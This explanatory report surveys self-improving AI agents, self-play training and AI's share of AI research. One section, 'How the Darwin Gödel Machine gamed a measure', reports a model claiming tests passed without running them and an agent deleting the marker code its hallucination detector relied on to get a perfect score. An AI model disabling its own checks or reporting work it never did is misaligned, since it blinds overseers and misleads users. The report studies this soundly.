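The Huxley–Gödel Machine (2025), from a group that includes Schmidhuber, scores an agent by its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 40% of tasks and its three children solve 35%, 36% and 38%. Agent B solves 32%, but its children solve 39%, 41% and 45%. B is the better ancestor despite its lower score, because B and its children average 39%, compared with 37% for A and its children. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes this as measuring performance across an agent's whole clade, the biologists' term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

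According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of every clade would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. This is because a Gödel machine must determine whether a rewrite is best for everything that follows, and a clade's value provides that information. In practice, the system has to estimate this value from the few descendants that already exist.

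### Letting the agent edit its improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on an overlap between its tasks and rewriting itself. Both are coding, so practice at one helps with the other. If its tasks were writing poems, getting better at them would not make it better at rewriting its own program.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tried to remove this dependence. A hyperagent is a single program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and an improver, which can edit both the task agent and itself. The improver starts with almost no guidance beyond an instruction to modify any part of the code, and it can consult the results of earlier versions. The system keeps an archive and chooses parents at random, much as before.

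On Polyglot the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The more interesting tests were outside coding.

In the first of these, the agent read machine-learning papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. The initial score was 0% because the answers were in the wrong format. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the real gain in judgement is closer to 20 points than to 71.

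The second task was to write reward functions, the formulas that define success for a simulated four-legged robot as it learns. The agents practised on making the robot walk forward. They were then tested on a task none of them had attempted, making it raise its body as high as possible. The score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 for a standard formula that rewards height directly. The robot nearly always learned to jump with the hyperagents' formulas, but often learned only to stand tall with those from a comparison system.

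That comparison system was the Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions that people had rewritten for each task. It scored 59% on the papers and 0.348 with the robot. The hyperagents did better on both, but not by a statistically significant margin. Their clear advantage was that they didn't need people to rewrite the instructions. Without that rewriting, the original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero on both tasks.

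### Whether the skill of improving carried over

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues next asked whether the improvers had learned something general. They took hyperagents that had practised on papers and robots and gave them a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each improver, gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader, and measured the gain in accuracy. They also transferred the two parts separately:

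| What carried over from the earlier tasks | Median gain in grading accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points | 0 to 13 |
| Task agent only | 10 points | 0 to 56 |
| Improver only | 62 points | 55 to 66 |
| Both | 63 points | 54 to 63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the improver. The trained improvers had added to themselves a record of which versions had scored well and a memory for plans and explanations. One agent noted that its latest paper reviewer accepted 94% of papers and was right only 52% of the time. It attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous round and set stricter grounds for rejection.

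This is the clearest evidence so far of an agent getting better at improving agents, but the scores overstate the effect. The graders again started at zero because their answers were in the wrong format, so an unknown part of the 62 points came from fixing the format. When the researchers let the improvers keep changing and ran the system for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier practice reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. Practice helped the hyperagents improve early on, but it isn't clear that it raised their final scores.

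A harder test started from ProofAutoGrader, a working grader that people had designed. An experienced improver raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. This gain is much smaller, but none of it came from formatting.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't claim to have shown accelerating improvement. That would require each gain to make the next one easier by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. Their system also still used a fixed set of tasks and tests, and in the main experiments it used a fixed rule for choosing parents.

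### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

None of these systems changes the model's weights. Hebbar and colleagues' system changed both the scaffold and the weights, but a separate model chose the changes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) reports a coding agent that alternates between changing its scaffold and changing its weights, and that proposes the scaffold changes itself.

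The agent runs on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. Each round has two stages. In the first, the model's weights stay frozen while it analyzes its failures and writes six revised scaffolds, one after another. The system keeps the scaffold with which the model solves the most practice tasks. In the second stage, the model trains by reinforcement learning inside that scaffold. Tasks it never solves during training become the practice tasks for the next round, so the scaffold always targets the current model's weaknesses.

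After two rounds, the average score on three software benchmarks had risen from 57.8% to 64.8%. Changing only the scaffold gave 60.1%, and changing only the weights gave 61.9%. Wei and colleagues also paired old and new parts on SWE-bench Verified:

| | Original weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| Evolved scaffold | 64.5% | 69.5% |

Improving the scaffold and improving the weights each help alone, and together they gain 8.5 points, compared with 6.9 for the two separate gains added up. The extra 1.6 points are only weak evidence that the two reinforce each other, because scores varied by up to 1.6 points between repeated runs. The main finding is that improving one doesn't reduce the gain from improving the other.

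Having a stronger outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, propose the scaffold changes still helped, and the average reached 66.3%. Opus's scaffolds were also much more useful than its example solutions. Training Qwen to imitate those solutions lowered the average to 54.6%, whereas putting the untrained Qwen in a scaffold designed by Opus raised it to 63.5%.

The scaffold changes that Wei and colleagues describe in detail, from a run with Opus, are modest. The new code warns the agent before it runs out of steps, rejects the first empty submission, prompts the agent to check function names against the project, and replaces a malformed submission with a clean record of the edits. These changes mostly prevent good work from being lost and do little to improve the model's programming.

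Other groups combine the two kinds of change in different ways. WHALE uses a fixed outside model to edit the scaffold, while HASE makes scaffold editing one of the actions its own model learns through reinforcement.

### How much is due to the model

A self-improving agent can look impressive simply because it started with poor tools. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, 80 rounds of rewriting brought o3-mini to 30.7% on Polyglot, slightly below the 32.0% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in the original scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 19.0% in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one. A better model was of little use in the original scaffold, where it had to overwrite a whole file to change one line.

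Models have since improved and no longer need much of this help. Xia and colleagues started with an agent that could use only a terminal. With Gemini 3 Pro, it solved 74.2% of SWE-bench Verified, far more than the Darwin Gödel Machine did after two weeks of rewriting its own code.

Improving a strong agent is also harder, for an arithmetical reason. Let p be the share of tasks an agent already solves. A change to its scaffold rescues a share r of the failures and breaks a share b of the successes. The net gain is

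(1 − p)r − pb

If r and b are both 10%, an agent that solves 20% of its tasks gains 8 points and loses 2, for a net gain of 6, while an agent that solves 80% gains 2 and loses 8, for a net loss of 6. *TransHarness* (2026) also concludes that to help a strong agent, a change must break much less for each failure it repairs. The success rate of Wei and colleagues' agent fell by 2.2 points on tasks that the original had solved in all eight attempts.

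*TransHarness* also reports a comparison from HarnessOpt-Bench, a test of automatic scaffold design. A simple scaffold that evolved automatically still did worse than OpenCode, a mature coding agent, when both used the same model on the same tasks. Rewriting can repair a crude program, but in this comparison it didn't match careful human design.

Another possible explanation for the gains is the number of attempts. Evolving a scaffold means running the agent on the same tasks many times, and repeated attempts alone raise the chance of a success. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with similar budgets. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of terminal tasks for agents, evolving the scaffold did no better than repeated attempts, and the evolved scaffolds helped little on new tasks. In games, however, evolving a scaffold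 for the particular task beat the search baseline by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on EdgeBench.

### Whether gains transfer

If an agent has really become better at programming, its new scaffold should help with other tasks and other models. The evidence is mixed, and the results depend partly on the direction of the transfer.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that had evolved there. The best Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, where the starting agent scored 20.0%. This makes sense because SWE-bench tasks often involve several files and so demand more of an agent's tools. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a scaffold that the Huxley–Gödel Machine had evolved on 60 Polyglot tasks gained 1.6 points on a multilingual version of SWE-bench and lost 3.4 on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

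Transfer between models has worked somewhat better. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench scaffold raised o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%, besides the large gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But its Polyglot scaffold added barely one point for each of two Claude models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but gains that small hardly support the claim.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a scaffold that evolved with GPT-5.4 and then helped every other model the researchers tried, with larger gains for models from other companies. But the size of the gain depended partly on how well the time limits suited each model. ELITE, the system in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), improves without scoring each new version on a benchmark. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, a scaffold that ELITE had evolved using a DeepSeek model did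 better on all three benchmarks than scaffolds from the Darwin and Huxley–Gödel Machines. This is encouraging for personal assistants, which have no benchmark for most of what they do.

*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) suggests why transfer is so uneven. Scaffolds that evolve for different models and programming languages share a general approach but differ in how they carry it out. For example, checking its work before submitting helps almost any agent, but which check helps depends on what its model tends to get wrong. An assistant that had rewritten itself to suit one model might therefore need to redo some of the work after its developer switched to another.

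### A benchmark that lost its value

Many of these results rest on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from public software projects. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

First, many of the tests are faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. For example, one hidden test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

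Second, some of the answers are in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, because the projects are public and AI developers train on public code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now also labels the benchmark "flawed".

The self-improvement results still have some value despite this, because they compare two scaffolds around the same frozen model, which has memorized the same answers in both cases. Faulty tests also matter most near the top of the scale, and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached only 50%. But a new scaffold might raise the score by drawing out memorized fixes, for instance through repeated attempts, and readers can't tell from the score whether this happened or the agent got better at programming. Comparisons between a 2025 agent and a 2026 one are much less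 reliable, since the newer model may have been trained on more of the answers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine had two weaknesses. Most of its choices depended on 60 problems from just two projects, Django and Sphinx. Also, when o1 diagnosed a failure, it saw the hidden tests for that problem, so it could in theory have passed on hints about the answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. The good score on Polyglot is also evidence against leaked hints, because hints about Django would not help there.

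OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro over SWE-bench Verified, and found fewer and milder cases of models remembering answers on it. Wei and colleagues' agent improved from 58.3% to 65.2% on SWE-bench Pro without practising on it, which is better evidence of real progress than a similar gain on SWE-bench Verified would be.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed a measure

A sound benchmark can still fail if the agent can change what the benchmark measures. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a particular fault. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote as if it had used its tools when it had not. In one case it wrote a command to run six tests and a report that all six had passed, without running anything.

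To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it really called a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a call. Each agent got a score from 0 to 2, based on whether it avoided imitating tool calls and whether it used its tools properly. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the code that checked for them.

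One agent legitimately scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool calls, and it removed made-up results from the model's text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of edits by deleting the code that added the markers. This left the checker with nothing to find, even though the model could still make up results.

The agent that had disabled the detector had the highest score in the archive. Hiding the checking code reduced such gaming but didn't prevent it, because the score still depended on a log that the agent's own program wrote. Similarly, an expenses agent evaluated by the number of errors in its log could reach zero by no longer logging them.

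## Models that train on what they produce themselves

A model can also improve by training on its own output while its scaffold stays the same. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the weights as more stable than changes to the scaffold. Weight changes may also carry over better to new tasks, since training helped with new types of puzzle in Lenton and colleagues' experiments, while notes barely helped.

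*LongZero* (2026) traces the idea back to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using records of human games. The rules of Go determine who wins, but a language model that trains on its own answers needs some other way to judge which ones are good.

### Eight tries at one problem

Most methods follow the same loop:

1. The model receives a set of problems or writes its own.
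2. It produces several answers to each problem. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
3. A checker marks every answer.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the answers that passed more likely.
5. The updated model starts again, usually with harder problems.

It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from its own answers. But suppose it solves a certain problem 30% of the time. If it makes eight independent tries, the chance that at least one is right is

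1 − (1 − 0.3)⁸ ≈ 0.94

Only 30% of the model's answers are right, but a reliable checker filters out the wrong ones before training, so the training data are better than the model's average answer.

A less reliable checker does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose it passes every right answer and also one in ten wrong answers. On the problem above, 81% of the answers that pass are right. On a problem that the model solves only 5% of the time, only 34% of the passing answers are right, so the model would train mostly on wrong answers.

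The 94% is also too optimistic in practice, because the tries all come from the same weights and so are not independent. A model that has learned a wrong formula will probably use it in most of its tries. A success rate of 30% is also usually an average over many problems, some much easier than others. If the model solves half of them 55% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, the average is still 30%, but eight tries produce a right answer to only 67% of the problems. Wei and colleagues' coding agent never solved some of its tasks during a whole stage of training.

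Many systems train on the wrong answers too, by comparing the answers to each problem with one another. A common formula for the strength of the adjustment is

(r − mean)/(standard deviation)

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, there is no difference between them and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is why the choice of problems matters so much.

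### Answers that a program can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model set problems and solve them. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and an output. The model writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program to get the output, so the model doesn't need to know the answer to its own question. The model then has to work out a missing part by predicting the output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or writing a program that fits some examples, and Python checks its answer.

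The system accepts a problem only if the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output when run twice. When the model sets a problem, its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. The reward is 0.75 for a problem solved in two of eight tries and 0.125 for one solved in seven of eight. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, although the formula gives the highest rewards for problems the solver rarely solves.

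The only example supplied to the model was a program that returns its input unchanged. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with about seven billion weights, rose from 40.2% to 50.4% on coding and mathematics tests, 1.8 points above the best comparable model that had trained on human-written problems.

Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose by 15.2 points even though all the training problems were about code. Models trained on human-written coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. The general version of Qwen also gained 10.9 points, so the coding version's gain can't have come mainly from recovering mathematical ability it had lost. Recovery may still explain part of it, because the coding version started out 3.6 points worse at mathematics than the general version.

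The "zero" in the name means that this stage of training used no human-written problems. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, and the size of the improvement depended on the starting model. The overall score rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights and 13.2 for one with 14 billion, but only 3.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from a different family.

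Researchers have since extended the method to other areas with a reliable checker. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a model that fails to prove a formal mathematical statement writes a related but easier one and tries to prove that. The proof checker Lean checks each proof. *Agent0* applies self-play to agents that use tools over several steps.

### A vote instead of a checker

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. It has no program to check the answers, so it treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. It keeps a question for training if three to seven of the ten answers agree with the most common one, and the Challenger gets the highest reward when half of them do.

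After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on mathematics tests had risen about 6.5 points from 42.6%. It rose only 2.4 points when the questions came from an untrained Challenger, so training the Challenger to ask better questions accounted for much of the improvement.

The method's weak point is that the voted answers become less accurate as the questions get harder. Huang and colleagues compared samples of these answers with GPT-4o's, which they treated as always right. By that measure, 79% were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third, so by then more than a third of the answers the Solver learned from were wrong. In the fourth round, its average score fell from 49.1% to 46.5%. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, scored best after the first round.

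### The model as its own judge

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an early attempt to have a model judge its own answers when neither a program nor a vote can determine which is better, as with two polite emails. Researchers first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new request and scored each out of five. The researchers trained it to make the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely, then repeated the process with the updated model.

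With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time at first, 15.4% after one round of self-training and 20.4% after two. The model also became slightly better at judging answers. When it compared two answers, its ranking matched the human one 78.7% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end.

However, the average length of its answers more than doubled, which may have influenced GPT-4's judgments. The researchers also preferred the later versions in blind comparisons, but these covered only 50 requests. The method didn't help with mathematics or logical reasoning, and the researchers concluded that it mainly helped the model make better use of its existing knowledge.

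Later work tried to improve the judge. Some researchers had the model judge its own judgements. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, report some of the strongest results so far. They argue that a fixed judge limits progress, because a model can't learn distinctions that its judge doesn't make. But a judge that trains on its own marks may only become more confident in its biases. They therefore trained the judge on pairs of answers where they had a separate reason to expect one to be better:

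- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer built up from solved parts of a task should beat one written in a single go.

These expectations are reasonable but won't always hold. Splitting a short email into parts might well make it worse.

J-Zero scored 4.2 points higher than earlier methods on tests with checkable answers and 8.0 points higher on tests without them. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and *G-Zero* (2026), another system designed for open-ended tasks, got worse after two. But J-Zero's judge started as an already trained reward model with eight billion weights, so the results show that a good judge can keep up with an improving model, not that a model can become a good judge without outside help.

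### Notes written for training

A model can also write training material about new information. For example, the expenses agent might need to learn a 20-page policy from the user's employer well enough to recall it without looking it up. Training on the policy's text itself works badly.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method that trains a model to write notes that are useful for its own training. The model first rewrites a text as notes. For an expense policy, it might write that a sandwich with a client counts as entertainment and a sandwich on a train counts as travel. The system trains a copy of the model on the notes, then tests the copy with questions about the text without showing it the text. It then trains the model to write notes like those that led to the best answers.

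The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and short encyclopaedia passages. The table shows how many questions the model got right after training on one passage or on 200 at once:

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before it learned to write better ones | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
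| Passage and the model's own notes, after it learned to write better ones | 47.0% | 43.8% |

With one passage, the model's improved notes were about as good as those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. With 200 passages, learning to write better notes added only 2.8 points, and most of the benefit came from having notes at all. Even at its best, the model answered fewer than half the questions correctly, so an assistant that needs the expenses policy would do better to look it up.

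SEAL is also slow. Testing one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the system has to train a copy of the model on the notes and then question it. A round that tests five sets of notes for each of 50 passages, one at a time, would take two to three hours. SEAL also has to be given questions and answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, but they didn't test this.

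People still chose what kind of notes SEAL should write. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model Qwen3-8B make that choice and select some of the training settings. Its best result was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best human-written instructions. The ideas it generated soon became very similar. Showing it a record of earlier ideas helped for a while but could also make later ones even more alike.

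### How self-training goes wrong

When a model trains on the majority vote among its own answers and the most common answer is wrong, it learns the mistake. The next version gives that answer more often, so the vote becomes more lopsided and the mistake looks more certain. *CoVerRL* calls this the consensus trap. Its remedy is to train the same model as a checker too, so that it can filter out answers that are consistent but wrong.

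Self-training also reduces variety. Suppose a model uses a correct but unusual method in 2% of its tries. The method appears in only about 15% of batches of eight tries, and training on the other batches makes other methods more likely. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes how repeated selection can make such alternatives harder to recover, even though the model may need them when its usual method fails. The study's remedy gives extra reward to answers with unusual reasoning.

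The questions can also become repetitive. R-Zero penalises questions in the same batch that share too much wording, but *R-Diverse* (2026) points out two gaps. The Challenger can repeat a kind of question from an earlier batch, or it can test the same skill in different words. For example, a question about trains and one about water tanks may need the same equation. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the Challenger a few human-written examples to keep its questions grounded.

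Wang, Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds to see how it breaks down (*When Updating Stops Being Learning*, 2026). The model's accuracy peaked in round 4 and began a clear decline in round 9. To measure how much new material each round contained, they trained a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then tested how much worse it predicted the next round's. By round 3 the difference was close to zero, so from then on the R-Zero model was mostly training on things it could already produce.

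This measure gave an earlier warning than the usual ones, and Wang and colleagues use it to decide when to stop training. But it detects novelty rather than truth, so it would also count new mistakes as new material. Other researchers attribute the decline to models exploiting flaws in the checker, to the loss of variety, or to models becoming no better at checking answers than at writing them. More than one of these explanations may apply to the same system.

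Training on new material can also damage what a model already knows. When Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages gradually got worse. A model can also lose behaviour that nobody is testing at the time, such as refusing dangerous requests.

Finally, most errands don't have answers that a program can check. *SARL* (2026) describes the lack of checkable answers as a bottleneck for training in any area where the right answer is ambiguous, and Huang and colleagues say that R-Zero is hard to apply to dialogue or creative writing. J-Zero's results suggest that a learned judge can help with writing, but many errands also involve actions that an assistant can't repeat. It can draft eight emails to a landlord and compare them, but it can't send all eight to see which gets the boiler fixed. To learn from the landlord's responses, it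 would need a realistic simulation of the landlord, and the quality of that simulation would limit the quality of its training.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do. They often test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. If training only improves reliability, the trained model should do better at k = 1, but the original should catch up when both get hundreds of tries.

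According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a study known as Limit-of-RLVR broadly found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers often raised success on a single try without increasing the number of problems a model could solve in many tries. Sometimes that number fell. A loss of variety could explain the fall. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time before training has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, but if training removes the rare method that works, that chance drops to zero.

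Theory also gives good reason to expect a limit. A model that fails every attempt at a problem gets no training signal from it, so standard training can't help with the problems that most require a new approach.

The way round this is to start with easier problems that lead up to the hard ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that a well-chosen sequence can take a model beyond its original limit, and the easier proofs in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* serve the same purpose. Wei and colleagues found that their coding agent stayed ahead of the original when both had up to eight tries at each task. This is some evidence of new abilities, but the original might have caught up with more tries. Their agent also had a better scaffold, which may account for part of its lead.

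In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch without any human text. A second model wrote small programs to generate sequences of symbols, and earned rewards for sequences that the first could almost, but not quite, predict. With more computing power, the first model got steadily better at predicting real data it had never seen. Since it had no earlier training, it must have learned something new through self-play rather than drawn on abilities it already had. Cowsik and colleagues call this an initial proof of concept, and predicting data slightly better is still far from doing useful work.

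AlphaGo Zero is an older example of the same thing, since it started with random moves. So self-play can create new abilities when the checker is sound and the problems get harder in small enough steps. The evidence that it has done so in language models is weaker, and much of the measured gain probably comes from better reliability. That would still be valuable to users, because an assistant usually gets one try at a task like booking a train, and a 90% success rate is much more useful than 30%.

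### Why a personal assistant seldom retrains itself

Most personal assistants run on a model that also serves many other people. If the expenses agent trained that model on its user's correction about client lunches, it might start filing other people's lunches under "entertainment" too. The user's private details could also appear in answers to strangers.

A provider could avoid this by giving each user a small set of extra weights on top of the shared model, and SEAL's updates already take this form. But the provider would have to store, load and test a separate set for every user. The extra weights would also work with only one version of the model, so the provider would have to retrain them after each upgrade. A line in a memory file is enough to record a fact about lunches, and it takes almost no work to store.

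The assistant usually can't retrain its model, because the provider controls the weights. The provider also decides whether and when to train on users' conversations, subject to the law and to any choice it gives users. If it does train on them, the improvement normally arrives months later, in a new model that the developer releases to everyone. People who run an open model on their own computer can retrain it whenever they like, but they still need a way to check the results and a saved copy to go back to.

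## AI systems that help to build their successors

Most personal assistants get new weights only when their developer releases a new model. AI systems now do much of the work of building new models, so the expenses agent may improve because an earlier model wrote code at an AI lab, even if the agent learned nothing from its own jobs.

The work has roughly five stages. It starts with a question, such as whether a model would learn faster if it read easier documents first. Testing this takes code that sorts the documents, then an experiment that trains several small models on sorted and unsorted text. Someone has to judge whether any difference is real and whether it would hold for a much larger model. If it would, the change goes into the training of the next model, along with many others.

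AI's share of the work varies from stage to stage. In the table, "alone" means without help once a person has assigned the task.

| Stage | What AI does alone | What AI does under direction | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Almost nothing | Suggests ideas; designs experiments on a problem that people have set | Set priorities and supply nearly all the main ideas |
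| Writing code | Many bounded changes and repairs | Most of the code | Set the goals and review the changes |
| Running experiments | Tunes code towards a fixed score | Sets up and launches runs | Decide which experiments are worth the computing power |
| Judging results | Checks code for bugs | Analyses data and drafts reports | Decide which results to trust |
| Training the next model | Watches the run and answers technical questions | Traces crashes and speeds up parts of the code | Decide what goes into the run, and whether to scale, pause or release |

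Anthropic has used internal records such as Slack messages to estimate how much of its AI R&D is done by AI. It rated the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading corresponds to AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of it reached AL5. The index is a prototype, and it measures how much of the work Claude does rather than how much that work matters to the next model.

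### Writing the code

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it counts lines regardless of quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, calculates that the increase would still mean that researchers' output had more than doubled if the code were as good and as concise as before.

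Staff report gains smaller than eightfold. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would require the AI to be as useful as having every technical employee work four hours for every one, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, which is very unlikely. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up.

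Code quality is harder to measure than quantity. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Another copy of Claude graded the sessions, and counted one as a success only if the user didn't have to correct anything.

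OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November 2026, estimates how often agents finish without help the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate to them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models for users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved, so better agents may not account for all of the rise.

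### Running experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the first of its two reports, estimates that in mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running, and researchers often run four or more agents at once. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total hours worked by human staff. The ratio measures only how long agents run, so eight hours spent stuck on a missing file count as much as eight hours spent rescuing a failed experiment.

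The same report announced that OpenAI had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system doesn't have to choose its own questions. The definition also doesn't set a success rate, so a system could meet it and still fail at most tasks that take an afternoon. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

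AI does best at experiments when someone else has set the goal and decided how to score the results. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

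The figure of 52 depends on how slow the code was to begin with, as Anthropic acknowledges. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a similar test that METR ran on code with much less room for improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as they can. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, through 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models an already fast version and let each spend up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR estimates, very roughly, that human contributors spend $2,500 worth of time on each 1%, so $10,000 of human work would have made the code about 4% faster.

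In Anthropic's test, Claude is far better than a person at speeding up code that nobody has worked on much. In METR's test, the best agent achieved less than half of what experts would have for the same money, on code that experts had been improving for almost two years. AI companies have both kinds of code, but their core training programs are probably closer to the code in METR's test.

Agents also run more routine experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. The company's computing power has also grown a lot, so the increase is not due to agents alone.

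### Judging results and choosing the question

At this stage people still do most of the important work, and the evidence about AI is harder to interpret. Anthropic looked for signs of research judgement in Claude models using real sessions from early 2026, in which its researchers used Claude to investigate problems such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude that could see how the session turned out compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done.

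Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. But these were moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so almost any sensible alternative might have won. On another 127 moments, when the researchers had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A model that won at rates of 64% and 20% in general would outdo the researchers overall only if they went wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since it compares models on the same moments.

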